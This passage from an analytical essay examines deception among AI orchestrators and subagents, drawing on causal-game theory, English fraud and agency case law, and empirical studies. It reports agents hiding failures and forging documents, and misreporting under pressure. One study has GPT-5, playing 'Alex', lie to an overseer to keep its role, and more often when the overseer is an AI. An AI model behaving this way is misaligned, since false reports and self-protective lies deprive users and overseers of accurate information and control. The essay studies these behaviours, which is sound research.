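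Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give a definition for the kind of graph on which causal games are based. Let Pa(*D*) be everything an agent sees when it makes decision *D*. The agent has perfect recall if its decisions can be put in an order such that, whenever *D*₁ comes before *D*₂,

Pa(*D*₁) ∪ {*D*₁} ⊆ Pa(*D*₂).

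An agent passes this test if, at each decision, it sees its earlier decisions and everything it saw when it made them. The merged agent fails the test whichever decision comes first, because it does not see the log when it writes the report and does not see the report when it words the delegation message.

Fox and colleagues distinguish forgetful agents, which lose an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, from absent-minded ones, which cannot tell whether they have already made a decision. In one example, Bob submits a move in a game and has to confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what it was. The graph represents this by omitting the arrow from the first move to the second. The merged agent is forgetful in the same sense.

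Such models are a standard way to represent teams. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) treats two colluding poker players as a single coordinator with imperfect recall. It uses a number, *k*, that reflects how unequally information is spread within a team. If *k* is 1, all the members have the same information, and the coordinator has perfect recall. An orchestrator and subagent that shared every log and message would be like such a team, so merging them would produce an agent with perfect recall.

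"Forgotten" is a figure of speech here, since the log still exists and the subagent never had it. The word is useful because it describes a familiar innocent mistake. Someone who reads about a fault in a program in March, forgets it, and says in June that the program is sound has said something false but has not lied.

The merged agent also lacks the intention to deceive. Leaving out the log yields an expected 1.9, which is 1 for the short message plus 0.9 for the report. Attaching the log and reporting accurately yields only 1, because the message is then long. If the agent were guaranteed the saving from a short message either way, attaching the log would yield 2, which is better than 1.9. The agent would then choose to be honest, so it intends only the saving.

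| Possible deceiver | Intends the person to deploy? | Person falsely believes the program is sound? | Deceiver believes it too? | Deception? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Orchestrator | No | Yes | No | No |
| Subagent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Merged agent | No | Yes | Yes, when it writes the report | No |

An analyst could still get the wrong answer by adding the missing arrow, so that the merged agent sees the log as it writes. An agent that saw the log would have reported the fault, because a true report is worth 1 to it and a false one is worth 0. The changed model therefore describes a better-informed system that would not have misled the person, and it does not explain why the actual system did.

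Merging the two agents can also hide a deception. Suppose the orchestrator gains 0.5 from deployment and expects the subagent to vouch for the program. On its own, the orchestrator intends the deployment and deceives the person. The merged agent, however, also receives the subagent's 1 for a true report. Leaving out the log now yields 2.4, and attaching it yields 1.45, or 2.45 if the saving from a short message is guaranteed. Because 2.45 exceeds 2.4, the merged agent intends only the saving, and the orchestrator's deception no longer appears in the analysis. The merged agent intends the deployment only if deployment is worth more to it than a true report. If deployment is worth 2, for example, leaving out the log yields 3.9, while attaching it yields only 3.8 even with the saving guaranteed. Combining payoffs assumes that the two agents' goals can be added together, which depends on when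 an orchestrator and its subagents should be treated as one agent.

### Designs that keep subagents ignorant

Developers decide in advance which information links a system has. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that there are often reasons to design AI agents to forget. But a developer could also cut a link so that the part that writes reports never receives bad news.

*Agency-Fraud* quotes a rule from the 1933 *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of American law, that helps tell these cases apart. The rule covers a principal who knows the truth. If he intends the agent to make a false statement, he is liable as if he had made it himself intentionally. If he does not intend this but should know that the agent will do it, he is liable as if he had made the statement negligently.

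If a developer denies the reporting subagent access to old logs because they slow it down, and has no reason to expect mistakes, the division of knowledge is innocent. If users have complained several times that reports approved programs with recorded faults, the developer should expect more such reports, and leaving the design unchanged is probably negligent. If the developer cut off the logs because reports that mentioned failures were hurting sales, the division is fraudulent. The subagent's transcript could be identical in all three cases.

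The information a design withholds can be evidence of the developer's intent. Deleting every log more than a day old saves space whatever the logs contain, but deleting only logs with failures in them saves little space and is hard to explain except as a way to obtain clean reports. Even a rule that applies to all logs can be a pretext if the developer chose it because the old logs were the ones that recorded the fault. The causal-game test would then be whether the developer would still have wanted the rule if customers were certain to deploy the program anyway.

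A badly organised system is not dishonest merely because its faults are serious. In *Stanford International Bank Limited v HSBC Bank plc* (2021), the failed bank at the centre of a Ponzi scheme sued HSBC, which had provided it with banking services. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *Corporate dishonesty getting your pleadings right*, Stanford alleged that HSBC had recklessly allowed systems and a culture to develop in which staff missed or ignored warning signs. The Court of Appeal said that running a bank so that nobody ever realised the truth was negligence, not dishonesty.

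The court did recognise "blind-eye knowledge", which resembles wilful ignorance in criminal law and requires a specific suspicion. CMS's *Quincecare and turning a blind eye* notes that a vague or speculative suspicion is not enough. A developer has blind-eye knowledge if they suspect that last night's log records a crash and disconnect the reporting subagent before it can read the log, but not if they only worry in general that subagents miss things.

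Negligence also requires a different remedy. A court can find negligence without establishing anyone's intent, because the question is whether someone took reasonable care. When the Armstrongs sued, Lord Justice Romer said that the law recognised nothing between fraud and innocence. In 1967 Parliament separated negligent misrepresentation from wholly innocent misrepresentation. A developer investigating a false report needs the same middle category, or they may call a careless design deceptive because the harm was serious, or excuse it because nobody lied.

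Training can also produce a division that no developer planned. If a developer rewards an orchestrator whenever a customer deploys a program, the orchestrator may learn to leave failures out of its delegation messages because that leads to more deployments. The orchestrator's policy then creates a fraudulent division. The developer may have been only negligent if they should have foreseen this result but did not want it.

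An innocent split in knowledge between parts can also end while the system is running. Dias discusses another judge's remark that a company should be liable for fraud if an employee knows that someone is making a false statement on its behalf and does nothing to correct it. She interprets this as adopting the statement. Suppose the orchestrator opens the status report before the person acts on it. It now has both the log and the false statement, and it can send a correction. If it stays silent because a correction would stop the deployment, it deceives the person from that point on, even though it had no part in writing the report.

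## Who is deceived when a subagent misleads its orchestrator?

Suppose now that the orchestrator is honest and the subagent lies. The subagent tests the program and sees whether it is sound. The orchestrator sees only the subagent's report and relays it, and the person sees only the orchestrator's answer. The program is again sound with probability 0.9. The subagent gains 2 if the person deploys and 1 if its report is accurate. The orchestrator gains an amount *w* if the person decides rightly, by deploying a sound program or holding back a faulty one. The person gains 1 for the same thing and deploys if the answer is "sound". The subagent can then expect:

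- from always reporting "sound", 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9
- from always reporting the truth, 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

These figures are the same as those for the orchestrator that doctored the log, with the roles reversed. The subagent therefore does better by lying about faulty programs, and as before, neither of the other two can do better by changing only its own policy.

When the program is faulty, the subagent deceives the orchestrator. It lies to make the orchestrator say "sound", because if the orchestrator were certain to say that anyway, the subagent could report the fault, still get its deployment and collect 3. The orchestrator falsely believes that the program is sound, because it would have warned the person if it had seen the fault. The subagent does not count as sharing that belief, because it writes "sound" whatever it sees. The same calculation applies to the person's decision,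 so the subagent deceives the person too, even though the orchestrator wrote every word they read.

The orchestrator deceives nobody, because it believes what it relays and did not want the faulty program deployed. An orchestrator that gains only from correct decisions intends the person to deploy sound programs, and it loses when a faulty one is released.

### What the orchestrator has at stake

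These verdicts hold for any *w* above zero. If *w* is zero, the orchestrator has no reason to change its answer when it learns of a fault, so its behaviour reveals no belief about the program. The orchestrator is then like the program that copies a log's result into a report, and the subagent deceives only the person.

The orchestrator may also gain some amount *d* whenever the person deploys. If *d* is smaller than *w*, the orchestrator would still warn the person about a fault it had seen, so nothing changes. If *d* is larger, it would say "sound" even after seeing the fault, so it no longer counts as believing that the program is sound. It also intends the faulty releases, since each is worth more to it than a correct decision to hold back. It therefore meets every condition for deceiving the person, even though it only repeated a report it had no particular reason to doubt.

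The case of the subagent that noticed odd timestamps raises the same difficulty. Under the traditional definition of deception, an orchestrator that takes a report to be true does not deceive anyone by repeating it.

### A subagent that only wants approval

Suppose instead that the subagent cares only about the orchestrator's decision, not the person's. It gains 2 when the orchestrator accepts its report as a pass and 1 for accuracy. The calculation is the same as before, with acceptance in place of deployment, so the subagent still lies and deceives the orchestrator. But it would also lie if the person were certain to deploy anyway, because it would still need the lie to get the orchestrator's acceptance. The deployment is therefore a side effect, as the loss of Alice's car was for Bob.

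The subagent therefore does not deceive the person, and the orchestrator doesn't either, because it believes the report. Under the causal-game definition, nobody has deceived the person, even though a lie led them to deploy a faulty program.

The result changes if acceptance depends on what the person does. For example, if the orchestrator passes the task only after the person deploys, deployment becomes a means to the subagent's goal, so the subagent intends it. The result would also change if the definition were widened to cover indirect intent, provided the subagent knew the orchestrator would repeat its report.

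Acceptance and deployment usually come together, so ordinary runs may not show which one a subagent wants. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. Researchers trained an agent on the game and then placed the coin directly in front of it. The agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. An observer could likewise tell a subagent that the person has already decided to deploy, and see whether it still reports a failed test as a pass. If it does, it probably wants the acceptance.

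Such a test can give the wrong result, because the added information may change behaviour for some other reason. In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4.

### An orchestrator that doubts the report

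Suppose the orchestrator loses 0.2 by opening the test log, and *w* is 1. A "sound" report is wrong one time in ten, so checking a single report avoids a loss of only 0.1 on average. Taken one at a time, the reports are not worth checking.

The orchestrator would still do better with a fixed rule of spot checks. A subagent caught lying gets neither its deployment nor its point for accuracy. So if the subagent knows that the orchestrator opens the log behind just over half of all "sound" reports, it does best to be honest, because lying about a faulty program yields slightly less than 1 and telling the truth yields 1. The checks lower the orchestrator's payoff by a little over 0.09 per program, because nine programs in ten produce a "sound" report, but they prevent a loss of 0.1 per program.

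A specific warning sign can make a single report worth checking. For example, if tests that normally take an hour finished in two seconds, the orchestrator might put the chance of a fault at 0.4. But if it also gains 0.7 from deployment, it does better to relay the report despite its doubts. The causal-game definition does not count this as deception, just as it did not when the subagent noticed odd timestamps and did not ask.

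In English civil law, fraud depends on what the speaker believed when making the statement. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a case about a tramway company's prospectus, the House of Lords held that a claimant proves fraud by showing that someone made a false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly (not caring whether it was true). A statement the speaker honestly believed is not fraudulent, even if the speaker was careless or had no reasonable grounds for the belief, though a court may treat the lack of grounds as evidence that the belief was not honest.

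By this standard, an orchestrator looks reckless if it doubts the report and would call the program sound whether or not it was. One that thinks the program is probably sound, but tells the person so without qualification, is harder to classify because it believes what it says less strongly than its words suggest. It could avoid the problem by telling the person that the tester reported a pass, that the tests finished suspiciously fast and that nobody has opened the log.

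### An orchestrator that rewards good news

An orchestrator can also contribute to a lie without intending to. Suppose it accepts every "sound" report immediately and questions every "faulty" one. A subagent that gains 2 from acceptance will then report "sound" regardless of what it finds. The orchestrator could instead demand evidence for every report, which would keep the subagent honest but take time worth 0.5.

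With *w* at 1 and no interest in deployment, the orchestrator gets 0.9 from accepting good news and 0.5 from demanding evidence. If the false reports were certain to come anyway, demanding evidence would yield 0.4, which is still less than 0.9, so the lies are not the orchestrator's reason for its policy. If the time saving were guaranteed, demanding evidence would yield 1, which is more than 0.9. The orchestrator therefore intends only to save time, and the lies are a side effect that lowers its payoff by 0.1.

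An orchestrator that questions only bad news may still be negligent under the *Restatement of Agency* rule, because it should expect false reports. If a developer penalised the subagent but left the orchestrator's policy unchanged, the system would still give the subagent an incentive to report falsely.

If the orchestrator gains 2 from deployment, it too wants the false reports, rather than merely being careless, because accepting good news yields 2.9 and demanding evidence yields 2.8 even with the time saving guaranteed. It would say "sound" even after seeing a fault, so it has no belief for the subagent to falsify, and the subagent does not care what the person does. With these payoffs, the orchestrator is the only deceiver, even though the subagent wrote the lie.

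### Fraud that passes through an innocent principal

Courts have dealt with lies that start with an agent and reach the victim through an honest principal. In *S Pearson and Son Ltd v Dublin Corporation*, the city corporation gave plans drawn by its engineers to firms bidding to build sewage works. The plans showed an old wall reaching nine feet below the surveyors' baseline. The contractors, Pearson & Son, bid less because of the wall. They later said that the plans had misdescribed it and that the work had cost them more as a result, and they sued the corporation for deceit, alleging fraud by the engineers. According to a published summary of the case, the corporation itself did not know that the plans were wrong.

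In *Pearson (S.) & Son Ltd v Dublin Corporation* (1907), the contract required the contractors to verify everything for themselves, and the trial judge thought this defeated their claim. The House of Lords disagreed and ordered a new trial. Lord Loreburn held that the clauses protected the corporation only against honest mistakes. If the contractors could prove that the engineers had committed fraud, the corporation would be liable even if it was innocent. The Lords did not find that anyone had committed fraud. Loreburn also left open whether an innocent principal could protect itself with a clause that expressly covered its agents' fraud.

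The engineers correspond to the lying subagent, the corporation to the orchestrator, and the contractors to the person. A notice telling users to check an AI system's answers resembles the clauses in the Dublin contract. A court that followed Loreburn might read the notice as covering errors, but not a falsehood that someone deliberately built into the system.

The result does not depend on treating the principal and agent as a single party, although Loreburn's statement that "the principal and the agent are one" seems to do so. On the narrower reading that the appeal judges adopted in *Armstrong v Strain*, the engineers' fraud reached the contractors through the "innocent channel" of the corporation.

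The same judges discussed a 1936 case in which Addis, who managed rent collection for a property company, supplied false information to a colleague who, unaware that it was false, passed it on to the other side in a deal. Judges have disagreed about whether the court found Addis fraudulent. Mr Justice Atkinson, who thought it had, stressed that Addis knew the statement was untrue and knew that his colleague was going to make it. That reasoning would count against the subagent that only wants approval, if it knows that the orchestrator will repeat its report, whether or not it cares what the person does.

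### Liability for someone else's fraud

The corporation could be liable without being dishonest because of vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer or other principal liable for certain wrongs by those who act for it. Lord Sumption explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Jetivia SA and another v Bilta (UK) Limited* (2015) that this rule does not attribute any wrongdoing to the principal. The principal is strictly liable, even if it knew nothing about the act or had forbidden it.

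In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the House of Lords held that a principal is liable for a fraud within the scope of the agent's authority even if the agent commits it for his own benefit. Courts still regularly apply this rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations made by agent* describes a 2025 decision in which a payment company was held liable to a currency broker for deceit by the company's agent, because the agent appeared to have the company's authority.

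One justification is that the principal chose the agent and put it in a position to mislead people, while the outsider had no say. That is a reason to make the principal pay, but it is not evidence of what the principal believed. In the release example, the company that runs the system could owe the person compensation even though its orchestrator was as thoroughly deceived as the person.

### When the agent's knowledge stays with the agent

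Another line of cases, beginning with *Re Hampshire Land Company* (1896), concerns whether a principal knows what its dishonest agent knows. Hampshire Land could borrow only with its shareholders' approval, and they approved a £30,000 loan from a building society at a meeting called without proper notice. Wills, who was secretary of both the company and the society, knew about the defect. *Is It Time to Kill Off Hampshire Land?* (Alcock, 2014) explains that a lender could normally assume that a company had followed its own procedures. If Wills's knowledge counted as the society's, the society could not assume this and would lose its claim for the money when the company failed.

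The judge, Vaughan Williams, refused to treat the society as knowing what Wills knew. He reasoned that if Wills had been defrauding the company, common sense would rule out inferring that he had told the society, and that the same applied to a lesser breach of duty. Although nobody had accused Wills of fraud, the case became the authority for the rule that a principal is not treated as knowing what an agent knows about the agent's own fraud on that principal.

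The lying subagent fits that rule well. It knows about the fault and hides it from the orchestrator, and the lie works only because the orchestrator does not know. It would therefore be perverse to attribute the subagent's knowledge to the orchestrator.

*Pearson* and *Hampshire Land* conflict only if a principal and agent must be treated as one person for every purpose or for none. The Supreme Court rejected that assumption in *Bilta*. Two directors, one of whom owned all the shares, had allegedly used Bilta to commit a tax fraud involving carbon credits, which left the company owing more than £38 million. When its liquidators sued the directors and their alleged accomplices, the accomplices argued that the directors' guilt was Bilta's own, so Bilta could not sue. All seven judges rejected this argument. Lord Mance said that a company can "rely on attribution for one purpose, but disclaim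 attribution for another". Bilta could treat the directors' acts as its own to show that it owed the tax, and still sue them for making it liable.

Treating the company and its directors as one would have made the directors' duties to it meaningless. The same problem arose in an English criminal case from the 1980s, in which two men accused of stealing from a company they wholly owned argued that it must have consented, since it had no will except theirs. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. If the owners and the company had a single mind, such a theft would be impossible, just as a subagent could not lie to its orchestrator if the two were treated as one agent.

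### Later limits on the *Hampshire Land* rule

Alcock objects that Vaughan Williams's reasoning is far too broad. Almost any agent who acts improperly also fails to tell the principal, so a company could escape nearly every claim that depended on what it knew.

Later courts therefore narrowed the rule. In a case decided in 2000, site managers at a building firm had taken part in a fraud on the tax authorities, using invoices for work nobody had done. When the authorities sought penalties, the firm argued that it was a victim too, because the fraud had exposed it to those penalties. The judge replied that the fraud had not been aimed at the firm, and he attributed the managers' knowledge to it. The Court of Appeal dismissed a similar argument by the Bank of India in 2005.

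In *Bilta*, Lord Neuberger went further and suggested abandoning the phrase "the fraud exception". In his view, there is no general rule that a company knows what its directors know, so no exception is needed. Whether to attribute an agent's knowledge depends on the nature and context of the claim. Lord Sumption kept the rule and the exception, but he too made the exception depend on who was suing whom.

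The UK Supreme Court's *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019) applied this approach to a claim against a careless outsider. Singularis's sole shareholder defrauded the company by telling its bank, Daiwa, to pay out $204 million of its money. Daiwa had a duty not to follow such instructions if it deliberately ignored obvious dishonesty or recklessly failed to inquire. Daiwa argued that the shareholder's fraud was the company's own. The court refused to attribute the fraud to Singularis, because doing so would make the duty worthless in the cases where customers most need it. Singularis still lost a quarter of its damages because it was partly at fault.

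| Who sues whom | Does the agent's fraud count against the principal? | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| An outsider sues the principal | Yes | The contractors and Dublin Corporation, if the engineers were fraudulent |
| The principal sues the agent or an accomplice | No | Bilta and its directors |
| The principal sues a careless third party | It depends on the purpose of the third party's duty | Singularis and its bank, where it did not |

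The purpose of a rule can also justify attributing a person's intent to a company that he victimised. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Aquino v. Bondfield Construction Co* (2024), the president of two construction companies and his associates had used false invoices to take tens of millions of dollars from the companies. A bankruptcy statute allowed the companies' representatives to recover the money if the companies had intended to defraud creditors. The president argued that his intent could not be attributed to the companies because he had been stealing from them. The court attributed it to them anyway, because the statute exists to protect creditors and would not otherwise have done so.

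The same approach would help resolve a dispute over a subagent that misleads its orchestrator. Suppose a plugin developer deliberately builds a testing subagent that reports success whatever it finds, and a company's orchestrator relies on it. If a customer sues the company, the company may have to pay even though the subagent misled its orchestrator. If the company then sues the developer, the developer should not be able to reply that the company's own system had the true results because the subagent was part of it. Someone who treated the orchestrator and subagent as one agent would have no answer to that reply.

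## What evidence is there that AI systems deceive in these ways?

Researchers have repeatedly found AI agents giving false reports to the users or supervisors they work for. There is much less evidence of orchestrators misleading people through honest subagents. Only some of the experiments use a real orchestrator with real subagents, and they count different things as deception, so their deception rates can't be compared directly.

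### Agents that hide a failure from the user

Guo and colleagues tested 11 models using their formula, which counts a report as deceptive if it looks like a success when the record shows a failure. Each model worked alone and reported to a user, so the experiment covers only the subagent's half of the release example, with the user in the orchestrator's place. They sabotaged each of 200 ordinary tasks in one of five ways and had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final answer disclosed the problem.

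| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average rate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Answered without reporting the fault | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the information needed | Gave a definite answer anyway | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | Answered from the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| There was no tool for downloading the document | Did not report that the download had failed | 72.0% |
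| The document did not exist online | Did not report that the download had failed | 60.7% |

The models differed widely. When the reading tool was broken, GPT-4.1 concealed the fault in 27.5% of tasks and Kimi-K2 in 97.5%. Agents sometimes wrote a document themselves and saved it as if they had downloaded it, in 22% of the tasks with no download tool and 45% of those where the document did not exist. These figures exclude files with any hint that they were synthetic. GPT-5 often made up documents too, but it usually labelled them as synthetic, so it counted as honest.

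Many of these agents were not simply mistaken. In one log, an agent searched for a drug's dose, recorded that it had found none, and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent had information that its answer was unsourced, so it probably meets the causal-game condition that the deceiver does not share the false belief.

It is less clear whether the agents wanted to mislead anyone, because the wording of the tasks accounts for some of the concealment. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which made it hard to report a problem. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% in DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% in Kimi-K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% in GLM-4.5. In a separate trial, they told the same models not to guess and to report any problem. Concealment also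 fell, but the models still concealed the problem in between 25% and 50% of tasks.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look complete, and that agents treat an error message as a minor glitch to work around. If so, an agent can produce a false report without aiming to deceive. This explains a guessed dose better than a forged document, which the agent has to write, save under the requested name and present as a download. But even an agent that forges a document may only be trying to finish the task, regardless of what the user believes. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't vary what the agent stands to gain from the falsehood.

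### Changing what the agent stands to gain

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, do vary it. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions each, with the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version gives routine instructions. The other adds one of four inducements:

- pressure, such as a warning that the agent may be replaced if it misses a deadline
- an incentive, such as a better ranking
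- an opportunity, such as a system that trusts the agent's own word that it has reviewed a file
- a conflict between honesty and some other goal

As in the previous experiment, the agents worked without an orchestrator, but the nine models were more recent and included Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6-Sol. Deception here means goal-directed behaviour in which an agent misrepresents the actual situation through false or misleading statements or actions. Each agent received the relevant facts, for instance an explicit message that a file did not exist, so ignorance is rarely an excuse. The model Claude Fable 5 judged the results, and it agreed with a panel of volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

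| Kind of task | Average rate, neutral version | Average rate with an inducement | Lowest and highest model with an inducement |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% | GLM 5.3-Flash 27.1%, DeepSeek V4-Pro 80.6% |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% | 37.3% | GLM 5.3-Flash 10.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 68.1% |
| Long tasks with many steps | 31.3% | 87.0% | GPT 5.6-Sol 47.8%, Grok 4.5 99.6% |

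The tool tasks most closely resemble the case of a subagent misreporting a test log, since the agent sees a result and has to pass it on. Misreading cannot explain the rise in false reports from about 10% to 51%, because an agent should misread the same tool message about equally often in both versions. The false reports depend on what else the agent has been told, which is some evidence that they serve a purpose.

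Obedience is a more serious rival explanation. In one example of a conflict, a department tells an agent reviewing a claim to preserve the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that hides contrary evidence to comply has misreported, but the department in effect asked it to. A further trial suggests that Claude Opus 5 sometimes recognised a combination of inducements as a request for dishonesty. With an incentive alone, the model deceived in 58.7% of cases and refused in 24.2%. When the researchers added pressure, a conflict and an opportunity, deception fell to 19.3% and refusals, often with safety warnings, rose to 57.0%.

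A single incentive looks less like a request, yet of the four inducements, incentives produced the highest rates on the tool tasks in eight of the nine models. This is the benchmark's best evidence of intention, but it isn't conclusive, because the agent may also just take a reward for a complete application as a sign that the user wants the application complete.

The results also show that routine testing may reveal little about a subagent. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of neutral cases and 99.6% of induced ones. A developer who tested it only on routine work would have thought it one of the most honest models available.

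### Reporting to an AI supervisor

In *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one AI agent, the performer, reports to another, the supervisor. The performer works through 14 linked tasks for a startup, from estimating the market to writing a launch plan, with up to three attempts at each. The supervisor reviews each attempt, gives feedback, and keeps scores for its trust in the performer and its satisfaction. The simulation sometimes introduces a complication, such as missing survey data or an investor's threat to withdraw funding.

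The supervisor is only a partial substitute for an orchestrator. It judges the work and sends it back, but the researchers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and the supervisor does not assemble the results into an answer for a person.

After each run, a separate AI auditor read the whole history and flagged any exchange in which the performer fabricated information, withheld it or evaded a question. Across 20 runs per model, the share of flagged exchanges ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for DeepSeek V3-0324, with GPT-4o at 63.7%. Fabrication was the most common type of deception in most models. An auditor given the whole history found 7.1% more deception than one given only the step after each complication, because some omissions and false statements came several turns later.

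DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o, the two models that the researchers examined more closely, usually deceived more as pressure increased. But GPT-4o's deception rate fell at the highest level, where it tended to begin by reminding itself to be honest. As with Claude Opus 5, an obvious temptation seems to have made the model more cautious.

These rates mix deception with other failures. A model that fills a gap in the survey data with invented figures may be trying to satisfy the supervisor by misleading it, or it may be doing what language models often do when asked for a detailed analysis without enough material. The auditor would flag both. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the source round for its citations. Gemini replied that it had "internalized" the requirements but kept citing incorrectly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini intended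 to misrepresent its compliance, but an agent that sincerely promised to do better and then failed would produce the same exchange.

The supervisor also did not always believe what it was told. Its trust was lower in models with higher deception rates, and for DeepSeek V3-0324 it averaged below −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of this low trust may reflect poor work rather than suspicion. Still, many of the flagged exchanges may have been unsuccessful attempts to deceive.

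### Lying to an AI overseer and to a human one

An agent may be less honest with another AI than with a person. In one experiment, GPT-5 played Alex, an AI that led a team at an analytics firm and had the long-term goal of keeping that team in operation. Alex had wrongly cleared a warning, which led to a failure, and it knew this from private data supplied by its own subagent. An overseer then asked what had happened. The prompt made clear that Alex could lose its role if it was honest and that the overseer would accept its report without an audit.

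| Who reviews the failure | Who is said to be behind the review | How often GPT-5 deceived |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A human | Nobody else | 56% |
| An AI system | Nobody else | 94% |
| An AI system | A human director | 58% |
| An AI system | An AI director | 90% |

Each of the two director conditions had 50 runs, and the director neither read the report nor decided anything. The recipient was an AI system in both, so the difference is unlikely to come from GPT-5 writing more impersonally to machines. GPT-5 seems to have responded to whether a human oversaw the process. When it lied under a human overseer, it left out the warning or described the delivery as automatic, while about half its lies under an AI overseer went further, for example by inventing a review. In a second scenario, where GPT-5 reported its team's performance figures, it again deceived an automated reviewer more often than a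 human manager.

Error is a poor explanation because Alex has the correct information in every condition. But the experiment does not settle what GPT-5 was trying to achieve. Telling the truth had a downside in every version, so there is no baseline to show whether GPT-5 would have lied with nothing at stake. The prompt also supplied Alex's goal, and GPT-5 may have been playing the part of a manager who protects the team. If GPT-5 learned in training to avoid lying to humans, that could explain the difference between the conditions, even if it never considered what would happen to Alex.

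This result also comes from only one model. Newer Claude and GPT models recognised the test too often to give usable results, and an older Claude model lied in at least 95% of runs regardless of who received its answer. If the pattern holds more widely, experiments with human users will underestimate how often a subagent lies to its orchestrator. Mentioning the human user in the delegation message might then make the subagent more honest, though nobody has shown that it does.

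Alex's subagent exists only as part of the story. It told Alex, its orchestrator, the truth, and Alex then lied in its own words. This reverses the case of the lying subagent, but Alex didn't use an unwitting tool to deceive.

### Orchestrators that trust a label

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Each model directed four subagents in up to three agent programs (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi) and could change files only through them. Without telling the orchestrator, the researchers gave one subagent a risky goal, which was to ignore a danger, carry out an attack hidden in the task, or try to gain more authority. The other three subagents served the user.

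The orchestrator also saw a label for each subagent, which could show its model, its tier or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. In some tasks the labels were false. One user asked for help freeing disk space with a cleaning tool that in fact deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to an outside subagent falsely labelled as a member of its own family, and another subagent checked the tool only after the deletion.

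Across 27,826 valid runs, the main results were:

- When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate was between 48% and 100% in each of the 16 combinations of orchestrator and program.
- With true family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks in OpenCode. With reversed labels, it did so in 74.6%.
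- When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

The second result may overstate the effect of the labels. In Mao and colleagues' paired examples, the labels and the set of models behind them both change, so some of the difference could come from the models.

The researchers scored who received authority and what harm followed, not what anyone believed or intended, so none of these figures is a rate of deception. The experimenters, standing in for an attacker, supplied the false labels, and a subagent need not know its own label. If the orchestrator was deceived about who it was dealing with, the attacker deceived it. A subagent told to ignore risks may have believed its own advice. The experiment therefore shows how easily an orchestrator can become an unwitting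 tool, but provides little evidence of how often subagents try to make it one.

An orchestrator that acts on a report after another subagent has contradicted it may have weighed the evidence badly rather than recklessly, and often it had no contradiction to weigh. In OpenCode, no response contradicted any other in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator chose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. The surrounding program also mattered a lot. The orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode but in only 20.0% in OpenClaw, even when every requested subagent had started work. An investigator therefore can't assume that an orchestrator knew something just because one of its subagents had found it.

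The researchers tried three remedies with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements. Proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three programs, apparently because it made the orchestrator trust them more. Requiring a check before any change helped in OpenCode and Pi but made most measures worse in OpenClaw, where few safer responses reached the orchestrator.

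Some evidence suggests that a strong model can do better. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, some of Anthropic's staff reported that the model resisted wrong conclusions from its subagents. These reports were users' impressions and included no rate or comparison.

### Teams in which nobody checks

When one agent notices a fault in a program and another, unaware of it, vouches for the program, neither need be dishonest. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how often something similar happens when a manager divides a job among eight coders that all run on the same model as the manager. The study compared this setup, which used a real orchestrator and real subagents, with a single agent doing the whole job.

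One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

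To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was harming patients, or to try to fix the problem after noticing it, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done so. Some agents that saw the harm ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Across the five models, the single agent's 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

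That analysis shows only a correlation, and a model that puts more weight on catching sepsis might also test more. The annotating model also had each run's result before it read the transcripts, although it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded. In a second job, a news recommender that had to trade off readership against misinformation, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

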